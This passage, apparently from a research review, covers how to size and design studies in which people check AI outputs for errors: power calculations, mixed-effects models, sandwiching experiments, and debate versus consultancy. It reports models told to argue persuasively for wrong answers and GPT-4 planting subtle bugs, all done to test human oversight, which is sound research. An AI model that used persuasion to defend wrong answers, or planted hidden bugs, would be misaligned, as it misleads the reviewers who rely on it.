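|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 94% |

A test with five bugs is nearly useless here because it reaches significance only if at least four of them happen to be named in the critiques. The circuit-board and chest X-ray experiments each had about five model errors. For a given number of bugs, the maximum chance of a significant result would be higher if the explanation helped equally with every bug.

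Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that the problem is general. When people respond to a fixed set of items, adding people raises power only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. Researchers often overlook this. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research field that found the average study had 80 participants and 12 items.

The standard remedy in the analysis is a mixed-effects model, which treats both reviewers and errors as samples from larger populations. For catching errors it might look like this:

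log-odds of a catch = b₀ + b₁E + (reviewer's skill) + (reviewer's extra gain)E + (how easy the error is) + (error's extra gain)E

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss. E is 1 if the reviewer saw an explanation and 0 if not, so b₁ is the average effect of the explanation. The four terms in brackets are random effects. The model estimates how widely each varies, and this variation affects the uncertainty about b₁. With only five errors, that uncertainty stays large no matter how many people take part. Researchers who leave out the variation between errors are likely to report effects that disappear with a new set of errors. Judd and colleagues think this problem explains many failed replications in psychology.

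Having too few reviewers can also leave a study with too little statistical power. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) varies the number of people who share the work from 3 to 75, keeping 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and finds that power drops sharply when there are only a few people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also finds low power in what was then the most common design in language research, three workers rating 100 items. In a typical dataset, such a study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which deals with comparisons between two AI models, describes cases where fewer items with more ratings each gave more reproducible results for less work.

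These findings are compatible. Judd and colleagues suggest enlarging whichever sample varies more, or the smaller one if they vary about equally. In research on rare errors, the smaller sample will usually be the errors.

Statistical power also depends on how researchers assign the errors. If 20 programmers judge ten bugs each, everyone could judge the same ten, or each could get a different ten, for 200 bugs in all. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same workload per person, giving everyone different items always provides more power. If researchers can't find 200 real bugs, they could compromise by dividing the programmers into five teams of four and giving each team its own ten bugs, for a total of 50.

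### How radiologists plan the same kind of study

Radiologists have faced this problem for decades because diseases are often rare and expert time is expensive. They use multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several doctors (the readers) each interpret the same scans (the cases), usually with and without some aid. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes the typical study as having four to ten radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without.

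Hillis and Schartz wrote free software for planning such studies and demonstrate it on an experiment in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery. The radiologists read two types of scan for each of 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The outcome was how often a radiologist rated a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random patient without one, the same kind of score as in the lie-detector experiment. Hillis and Schartz then asked how many patients a new study would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in this score between the two types of scan.

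The new study would need 134 patients with eight readers, 170 with six and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Having too few readers therefore puts a ceiling on the study, as having too few cases did earlier.

The number also depends on how widely the researchers want their conclusion to apply.

| With five readers, the conclusion applies to | Patients needed |
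|---|---|
| Other radiologists and other patients | 213 |
| These five radiologists, with other patients | 126 |
| Other radiologists, with these patients only | 166 |

A software company that wants to know whether critiques help its own five reviewers could reasonably choose the second option and save a lot of work. The third would rarely make sense for catching model errors, since the goal is to catch bugs the model hasn't written yet. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't say which of these conclusions their analysis supports.

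### The same reviewers in both conditions, or different ones

In a within-reviewer design, each person works both with and without the explanation, while in a between-reviewer design each person does only one. The within-reviewer design needs fewer reviewers for the same precision because it compares each person with themselves, which largely cancels out differences in skill.

In the running example, if the explanation helps everyone equally, a within-reviewer study needs 108 × (1 − ρ), or about 97, judgements of wrong code per condition. Twenty programmers could supply them, each judging five bugs with critiques and five without. A between-reviewer study needs 205 judgements per condition and about 41 programmers. Hillis and Schartz found a smaller saving in readings but a similar one in people. For aorta scans, eight readers and 2,144 readings could replace 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

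The drawback is carry-over, which means that working in one condition changes how a person works in the other. The simplest form is memory. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 258 scans without AI and then, after a two-week break, read the same scans with it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have remembered some of the lesions. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice could also account for part of the improvement, including the fall in median reading time from six seconds to three.

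A programmer who has seen a critique name a bug cannot easily forget it, so showing them the same code twice is a poor idea. Researchers can instead show each programmer different code in each condition, with each bug appearing with a critique for half the programmers and without one for the other half. This also averages out differences between bugs. Saunders and colleagues similarly sent each summary to six people, one for each condition, and made sure none had read the original text before.

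A subtler kind of carry-over remains. Critiques may teach programmers what sort of bug to look for, so that they later do better even without critiques. Suppose half the programmers start with critiques and afterwards catch 33% of bugs unaided, instead of 27%. The average catch rate without critiques rises to 30%, and the measured gain shrinks from 18 points to 15. By the basic formula, detecting a 15-point gain takes 160 judgements per condition instead of 108. The larger sample restores the power, but the estimated gain is still three points too low.

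Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only people's first sessions, before anyone has switched conditions. Carry-over can't affect that comparison, but it uses half the data and loses the advantage of testing the same people twice. If an explanation is likely to teach people something lasting, a between-reviewer design is probably worth the extra reviewers it needs.

### Finding power by simulation

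No simple formula covers a study in which reviewers vary, errors vary, and some people review more code than others. Researchers can instead invent the study on a computer many times over:

1. Choose the catch rates the study should be able to tell apart, and how much reviewers, errors and the benefit of the explanation vary. These figures can come from a pilot or from similar earlier studies.
2. Draw a set of imaginary reviewers and errors, and decide at random, using those rates, whether each reviewer catches each error.
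3. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, and record whether the test detects a difference.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of runs that detect the difference is the power.

Running the simulation again with a gain of zero is a useful check on the planned analysis. The test should then report a difference in about 5% of runs. If it does so in 20%, the analysis is faulty, often because it ignores variation between reviewers or errors.

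A power estimate from simulation has its own margin of error, which shrinks as you simulate more studies. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated 300 studies with 60 items and estimated an 87% chance of ranking the systems correctly, with a 95% range from 83% to 91%. With 2,000 simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about two percentage points. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which compares AI-simulated therapy patients, used 300 simulated studies to decide that five counsellors were enough to judge 25 pairs of patients.

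A simulation will underestimate the sample needed if it assumes too large an effect. Xu and colleagues tested whether combining people's answers with a model's would beat the model alone. They simulated 2,000 experiments at each sample size, assuming the 1.6-point advantage found in an earlier study (89.3% against 87.7%), and estimated that 1,500 questions would give 90% power. They gathered 1,586 but set 40% aside to calibrate the method, leaving 952 for the test. The advantage was only 0.4 points. Detecting an effect a quarter as large as expected takes roughly sixteen times the sample, so even the full 1,586 questions would have been far too few.

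### Sizing the false-alarm comparison

The number of correct outputs needs its own calculation. The study with 108 wrong and 108 correct pieces of code per condition has 80% power for the catch rate. But if the explanation only makes people more suspicious, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%, the study has just a 46% chance of detecting that rise. The results could easily show a higher catch rate and no significant change in false alarms, which would make the explanation look successful when it had only made people more suspicious.

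Detecting the rise with 80% power requires 246 correct pieces per condition, by the same two-proportion formula. With the 108 wrong pieces, each condition has 354 pieces, about 30% of them wrong, and takes 295 hours of work instead of 180. An even split between right and wrong outputs is therefore not necessarily best.

Researchers often want to show that false alarms have *not* risen much, and failing to find a significant rise does not show this. The proper tool is a noninferiority test, which Hillis and Schartz's software also covers. The researchers choose the largest rise they could tolerate, called the margin, and claim success only if the data rule out anything that large. If the false-alarm rate is really 5% in both conditions, the number of correct outputs needed in each is

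n = (zα + zβ)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / margin²

The margin should depend on how much worse a missed bug is than a false alarm. In the running example, the explanation catches 18 more bugs per 10,000 pieces of code. If a missed bug is as bad as 50 false alarms, those catches would offset 900 false alarms, or a rise of 9.1 points in the false-alarm rate. Ruling out a rise that large takes only 91 correct pieces of code per condition. If a missed bug is as bad as 11 false alarms, the margin is 2 points and the study needs 1,865 correct pieces per condition.

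A study with few correct outputs can only roughly estimate how often reviewers recognise them as correct. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* had 29 negative cases, equivalent to correct outputs here, in its main comparison. One expert classified 65.5% of them correctly, with a 95% interval from 47% to 80%.

### When reviewers find no errors

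When a team reviews a batch of outputs and finds nothing wrong, it can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the error rate. With no errors in n outputs, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

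Finding no errors in 300 pieces of code therefore means the error rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 pieces with no errors. Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used a sample of 1,250 patients, so that if none had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

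The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error they look at. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, and in code review thoroughness can change the result a lot. If programmers catch only 27% of bugs, finding none in 300 pieces of code puts the upper limit on the bug rate at 1% for bugs they would catch, and at about 3.7% (1% divided by 0.27) for all bugs.

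The same rule applies to a perfect catch rate. If reviewers with an explanation catch all 50 wrong outputs, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Fifty judgements of the same five bugs would justify even less confidence.

### What a null result is worth

If researchers test critiques on 500 ordinary pieces of code per condition, programmers in each condition will see about five bugs. The power to detect a rise from 27% to 45% in the share of bugs caught is then below 10%. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that critiques produce that rise and a 50% chance that they have no effect. After a non-significant result, that person should still put the chance of the rise at about 49%. With 80% power, the same result would lower it to 17%.

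A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains when a study reports "no significant difference". In Kwon and colleagues' study, radiologists caught 94.2% of cancers without AI and 96.3% with it. The gain of 2.1 points was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 5.6. Radiologists missed 5.8% of cancers without AI, so the data are compatible with AI raising that share to 7.4% or cutting it to 0.2%. Kwon and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change in how well radiologists ranked scans by suspicion, and they found one, but the study was too small to settle whether radiologists would miss fewer cancers with AI.

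The same study found a clearer effect on the 33 of 258 scans that the AI misclassified on its own. The six radiologists judged those scans correctly 90 times out of 198 without the AI's help and 71 times out of 198 with it, a statistically significant drop. So those 33 scans were enough to show harm, although the averages over all 258 mostly improved.

After a null result, some researchers calculate the power their study had to detect the effect they observed. Xu and colleagues did this for their 0.4-point advantage and got 5.4%. A test at the 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time even when there is no effect, so 5.4% means only that the observed advantage was tiny compared with the noise. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval instead, and cite statisticians who argue that power calculations add nothing once the interval is known.

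Low power also exaggerates the positive results. With 27 judgements of wrong code per condition, a quarter of the number required, the catch rate has to rise by about 25 points for the gain to be significant. So if the true gain is 18 points, every study of that size that reports a significant gain will overstate it.

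## Using experts' answers to test non-experts

To count the errors that reviewers catch and miss, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong without the reviewers knowing. One way to arrange this is to choose a task that experts do well, a model does fairly well, and the reviewers cannot do reliably on their own. Reviewers judge the model's answers with whatever help the study is testing, and researchers check those judgements against the experts' answers. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the reviewers' and the experts'. Its main advantage is that the errors can be ones the model makes while answering normally.

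### The three roles

Sandwiching began as a proposal about training. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) noted that models already outdid most people in some areas. She suggested using those areas for small-scale studies of how people might supervise systems that outdo everyone. *AI alignment prize suggestion*, a forum post, gives an example from coding. Software engineers first train a model to write short functions, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code then look for another process that trains a model equally well.

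Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the three roles:

- The experts can do the task or judge it reliably. They take part only at the end, when they score the result.
- The model has most of the knowledge the task needs but doesn't use it reliably.
- The non-experts understand what the task asks, but they lack some knowledge or skill and cannot do it or check the model unaided.

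The non-experts may use any method that doesn't involve the experts' help or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied with their work, the experts score it, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The eventual goal is a method that works the first time without experts, because there will be no experts to consult when a model's knowledge exceeds any person's.

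In the code example, senior engineers could be the experts and trainees the reviewers, half with critiques and half without. At a minimum, trainees with critiques should catch more bugs than those without, at a similar false-alarm rate. A harder test is whether they beat the deference baseline, the accuracy of someone who accepts everything. Full success in Cotra's sense would mean that the trainees judge the code as well as the engineers do. The trainees should also have good reason to think they have succeeded, because outside the experiment nobody will check their judgments.

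Hiding the answers takes some care when reviewers can look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) took questions on law and surgery from published study guides, reworded them and added irrelevant details. Experts then checked that each altered question still had a clear answer, and adjusted it if necessary. Finally, the researchers checked that a Google search for the new version did not return the original. They let participants search the web but told them not to use chatbots.

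### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified version in 2022. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and the non-experts could only talk to the model, not retrain it. One task used four-choice questions from a test called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used questions about short stories from a dataset called QuALITY. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find information in it.

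| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People talking to the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it. On each task, they closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score.

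Their confidence was less encouraging. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. When the combined answer had 99% confidence, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants on each task. Each task originally had five participants, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who did far better than the others without the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). The exclusion makes sense because these people did too well to count as non-experts, but it also removes the people a model is least likely to help.

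Participants also learned the right answer after every question. This helped them see which ways of questioning the model worked, but people supervising a model in practice would not have that feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference to scores, which rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

### Checking the model or deferring to it

Bowman's participants reported asking the model about each answer separately, clearing its memory of the conversation and asking again, and looking for contradictions. If this caused the gain, people had learned to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

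Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

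A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four choices on the others will score k + (1 − k)/4. Bowman's participants scored 57.2% alone, which makes k about 43%. If they answered that 43% themselves and copied the model on the other 57%, where it might be right 57.2% of the time, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

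They actually scored 75.4%. The calculation overestimates how well the strategy works, because it assumes that people always know when they have the right answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the others. Still, it shows that the entire gain could have arisen without anyone judging the model's reasoning.

The transcripts do not prove that this happened. People probably ask more questions when a problem is hard, and they get hard problems wrong more often, so the long conversations may not have done harm. On the stories, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, point out that participants could not already know the plot of a story they had no time to read. Some asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. A quotation is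 quick to verify, so the story result fits Fok and Weld's argument that help works when it makes an answer easy to check.

A reviewer who relies on their own knowledge where they can and defers to the model on the rest is a poor safeguard against rare errors. As a model improves, it stops making mistakes on things that ordinary people know, so most of its remaining errors are on questions where the reviewer would defer and approve the wrong answer.

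### Conversations about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions whose answers people would rarely know. They gave 192 online workers four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict formal grammar. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People gave a first answer, talked to the model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they had instructions on how to cross-examine it.

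People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time. From the published figures one can reconstruct roughly what happened:

| | Rejected the model's earlier answer | Accepted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 72 | 120 | 192 |
| Model right | about 103 | about 473 | 576 |

The catch rate was 37.5% and the false-alarm rate about 18%. People rejected more correct answers than wrong ones, so they would have done better by accepting everything. Even the catch rate is less impressive than it looks, because with two choices, rejecting one answer means picking the other, and a reviewer who tossed a coin would catch half the errors (and reject half the correct answers).

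Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations that ended in a catch. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer instead of the wrong one it had given in the earlier test, so there was no longer an error to catch. Another 12 either looked like luck, slips or prior knowledge, or broke the rules. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the 192 wrong answers, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. That share may fall with a stronger model, which would probably contradict itself less often.

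Before the conversation, half the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and Recchia and colleagues did not find this difference significant. But when the model was wrong, those who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the four-point overall increase would mean an increase of about 16 points when it was wrong.

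This is the study's most promising result for catching errors, but it needs to be replicated. The comparison was exploratory, so Recchia and colleagues had not committed to it in advance, and each group made only about 96 judgements of wrong answers. The arguments may also have worked mainly by making people more suspicious. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the study found no clear sign that the effect depended on whether the model was right. Kenton and colleagues had earlier found a similar improvement on wrong answers when weak language models were the judges, but those judges also did worse when the stronger model was right, which is what added suspicion would produce.

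Recchia and colleagues also tried Cotra's original goal of improving the model. They showed GPT-3.5 each person's conversation and asked it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. No conversation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by the ten points needed to earn a bonus. The conversation that came closest, at 84.9%, was from someone whose very long exchanges seem mainly to have given the model more chances to reconsider.

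### Twenty minutes of research per question

One possible reason for the poor results was that people had about seven minutes per question and no way to check facts. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of web research on each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. For each question, everyone saw an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which got 36 of the questions right. Half also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. For a Lojban translation, one of these questions was about the exact meaning of the verb.

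| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting every model answer | 75% |
| Model's answer and web research | 74% |
| Model's answer, research guidance and web research | 73% |
| Web research without the model (10 people) | 73% |

The guidance did not help. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% range for its effect of roughly three points worse to one point better. A one-point overall gain would raise the catch rate by four points if it all came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong. The study therefore had enough participants to rule out, for these 48 questions, an improvement large enough to interest a software company. The two groups' catch rates did not differ significantly.

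People became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. One participant, who had followed all the guidance for a question the model got wrong, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A person who searches hard for evidence against a wrong answer and finds none has some reason to trust it more. But average confidence in wrong answers rose, and it would have fallen if people had been weighing the evidence well, because their searches would have discredited some of those answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Misleading web pages could explain part of it, since there were only twelve wrong answers and a few bad sources might affect several of them.

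Poor guidance contributed too. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions for the twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and only 55% of the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The guidance also made people move less towards the model's right answers than other participants did, while they moved just as far towards its wrong ones.

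The ten people who never saw the model's answers scored about the same as everyone else, which suggests that an answer with a 75% chance of being right added nothing to what people could find by themselves. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. This is only a hint that seeing the model's answer first may make a good researcher less accurate, because the group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

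### What the judgements cost

Each of the 106 participants judged twelve wrong answers, for a total of 1,272 judgements, compared with 192 in the conversation experiment. At $17.50 a question, each participant earned $840 before bonuses. The fees totalled $89,040, or $70 for each judgement of a wrong answer.

The price was this low only because a quarter of the answers were wrong. If 1% had been wrong, each judgement of a wrong answer would have cost $1,750, and 1,272 of them would have cost about $2.2 million. A 25% error rate also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, because they see a mistake about every four questions. Neither experiment shows what reviewers do when only one answer in a hundred is wrong.

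The 1,272 judgements covered only twelve distinct errors. In Recchia and colleagues' statistical model, the standard deviation between questions was about three times that between participants (0.85 against 0.29 on the log-odds scale), so testing more errors would have helped more than recruiting more participants.

Studying errors at their natural rate also takes more of experts' time, because they have to check the correct outputs as well to find out which ones are wrong. Checking the 10,800 pieces of code in the earlier calculation would take one expert about 5,200 hours at 29 minutes each, the median time that doctors spent on each question in the collection described next.

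### A stock of marked errors

Researchers can avoid some of this work by reusing solutions that experts have already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones.

| Dataset | Usable solutions | Source of the errors | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 | GPT-4's own mistakes | Exam key and two doctors |
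| CELS (law, surgery, Lojban) | 372 | Models arguing for each of two answers | Two or three specialists per sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 382 | Drafted by GPT-4, then often made subtler by experts | Specialists, most with doctorates |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | 190 | Planted by GPT-4 | The researchers' own review |
| Python650 (code) | 633 | Planted by GPT-4 | Test cases and two programmers |

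The notes record the real flaw, so researchers can also count how often reviewers reject an output for the right reason. This measure is stricter than counting all correct rejections, which gives a reviewer credit for rejecting buggy code even over a fault it doesn't have. A programmer who then "repairs" the imaginary fault leaves the bug in place. The two scores can differ, at least for models. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the flaw.

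The medical questions show that an answer key can be unreliable. Recchia and colleagues picked questions that GPT-4 found hard, and each doctor agreed with the official exam answer only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither doctor chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside. The questions may have been too difficult, the key may have been wrong, or doctors trained in Britain may have followed different rules from those in the American exam.

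The doctors could see GPT-4's answer while they worked, which may have influenced them too. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned the doctors that the model did badly on this set. One doctor, who had judged every question, then changed noticeably: agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the exam key rose from 46% to 58%. The other doctors hardly changed. Experts who write an answer key should probably commit to their own answers before they see the model's.

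A few mistakes in the answer key do little harm when half the outputs are wrong, but they can ruin a study of rare errors. Suppose engineers find all 100 bugs in the 10,000 pieces of code but also mark 1% of the 9,900 correct pieces as buggy. Of the 199 pieces now marked buggy, 99 are correct. Reviewers reject only 5% of those 99, so a critique that raises the catch rate from 27% to 45% appears to raise it from 16% to 25%. The gain looks half its true size, and detecting it takes about 310 judgements per condition instead of 108. A second expert should therefore check every item marked wrong, which is practical because there are few of them.

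### When models pass the experts

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and they are getting harder to find. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on the same datasets for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. On the medical questions, a single doctor identified the real flaw in 34% of flawed answers and the best model did so in 80%. On most of the datasets, the best models equalled or beat the estimates of expert performance.

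Experts can stay ahead of models for longer by working in teams and taking more time. The medical answer key combined the views of two doctors and the exam's authors, while the doctor in the comparison worked alone. Once models outperform even expert teams, the correct answers have to come from a source other than experts.

Another model could do the marking. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a sandwiching design to test a system that helps people describe the website they want. In most of the trials, one language model played the non-expert and another replaced the expert, counting how many of the user's requirements the final document met. Zhou and colleagues checked both against real people. Replacing people with models makes experiments cheap, but a model marker is risky for studying missed errors because it may share the blind spots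 of the model that made them.

For code, researchers can use tests to label programs as correct or buggy. Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert a subtle bug in each program and kept only the programs that then failed a test. Two programmers also examined each program, and a computer science lecturer decided the 32 cases where they disagreed with each other or with the label. Tests can label thousands of programs at little cost, which is useful when errors are rare. But a program with a bug that no test covers will be labeled correct, and a reviewer who spots that bug will be marked as raising a false alarm.

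Formal proof avoids this gap. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument written in the checker's formal language, so it can confirm results that no available expert could judge. The formal statement still has to mean what people think it means. A missing proof doesn't show that a claim is false, so researchers need a proof of the opposite or a counterexample to mark an answer wrong. For some of their Lojban questions, Recchia and colleagues used a simpler tool of this kind, a program that decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Even so, one of their two Lojban experts objected to 18 of the 48 questions in CELS because speakers disagree about some of the rules.

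A study that uses tests or proofs has to hide the results from the reviewers. In practice, people would look at the results, so such a study is useful only as a guide to work that has no automatic check. It is still unclear whether reviewers behave the same way on both kinds of work.

Other answers become known only later, so researchers can score a reviewer's judgement of a forecast once the event happens, or wait to see whether a patient develops the disease. But people's decisions affect what anyone later finds out. If a company runs only the code its reviewers accept, it will eventually learn about some of the bugs they missed, but it will never learn which rejections were right, so it can't calculate the catch rate. To do that, it would also have to run the rejected code somewhere a failure does no harm.

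Researchers can also create the difference in knowledge themselves by hiding information from the reviewers, as the five-minute limit on the stories did. Anyone who reads the whole story can supply the correct answer, so the method keeps working however capable the model becomes. For code, reviewers might see one file while the researchers see the entire program. Recchia and colleagues doubt that success under such restrictions will carry over to harder, more realistic problems. Reviewers who only lack information can catch an error once someone shows them the right line, but that may not be enough for reviewers who don't understand the subject, such as surgery.

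## Assigning a model to argue for wrong answers

Sandwiching can use the errors a model makes by itself, but a good model makes few of them. Researchers can get as many as they want by instructing the model to defend wrong answers. Each question has one right answer and one wrong one, and a coin toss decides which one the model must argue for. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the assigned answer is right reads the argument, usually asks some questions, and then accepts or rejects the answer. This design is called consultancy. In a debate, two copies of the model argue for opposite answers and the reviewer picks one.

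Consultancy is closer to ordinary review than debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Suppose researchers have 200 programming problems, each with a working solution and a buggy one. If the model chooses which solution to defend and is right 95% of the time, reviewers see about ten buggy solutions and 190 working ones. If a coin toss decides instead, they see about 100 of each, so the study has roughly equal power to detect a change in the catch rate and a change in the false-alarm rate. Researchers can also have the model defend each solution to every problem in separate runs, which keeps the wrong answers from being concentrated in the hardest problems.

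### Experiments with human reviewers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

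The debate result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group, so the 95% range for their final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed would have improved on average. Adding the participants who read a debate before discussing it in groups makes the evidence stronger. Just after reading, the combined sample was right 61.3% of the time, clearly better than guessing. It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, because the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be chance.

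*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of judgements. Its 68 participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

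The way people decided changed much more than that small drop suggests. The published results are enough to calculate how often people disagreed with the consultant's answer before and after hearing its case.

| | Before the consultancy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (consultant wrong) | 61% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate (consultant right) | 38% | 16% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Listening to the consultant made people much more willing to accept its answer but hardly any better at telling whether it was right. They accepted 73% of the consultant's answers, although only 49% were correct.

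### The earlier results

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. It used hard questions about short stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues had used. Debaters and consultants could read the whole story, but reviewers saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, both argued and reviewed. When people argued, reviewers were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, reviewers were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to tell which worked better.

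In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters. For each turn, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 arguments and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Their 21 trained reviewers made 953 judgements about 47 questions. The reviewers were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% in a separate test where people saw only the question and the two answers. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers.

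More persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their case for wrong ones. An opponent can answer that case in a debate, but the reviewer in a consultancy has to find the missing evidence alone. People failed to get that evidence from the consultant in 74% of the consultancies they misjudged.

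These results depend heavily on the story being hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the two designs on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, most of them weaker, judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer without help. A programmer reviewing code usually has the whole program available, so the large gains on the stories may not carry over to code review.

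### The trouble with even odds

A coin toss decides whether the model argues for the right or the wrong answer in these experiments, so a reviewer who always accepts its answer is right 50% of the time. With a model that is wrong once in a hundred answers, that reviewer would be right 99% of the time. Recchia and colleagues object that experiments with this design therefore cannot show how people behave when they know the model is usually right. A reviewer who understands that the odds are even has no reason to defer to the model.

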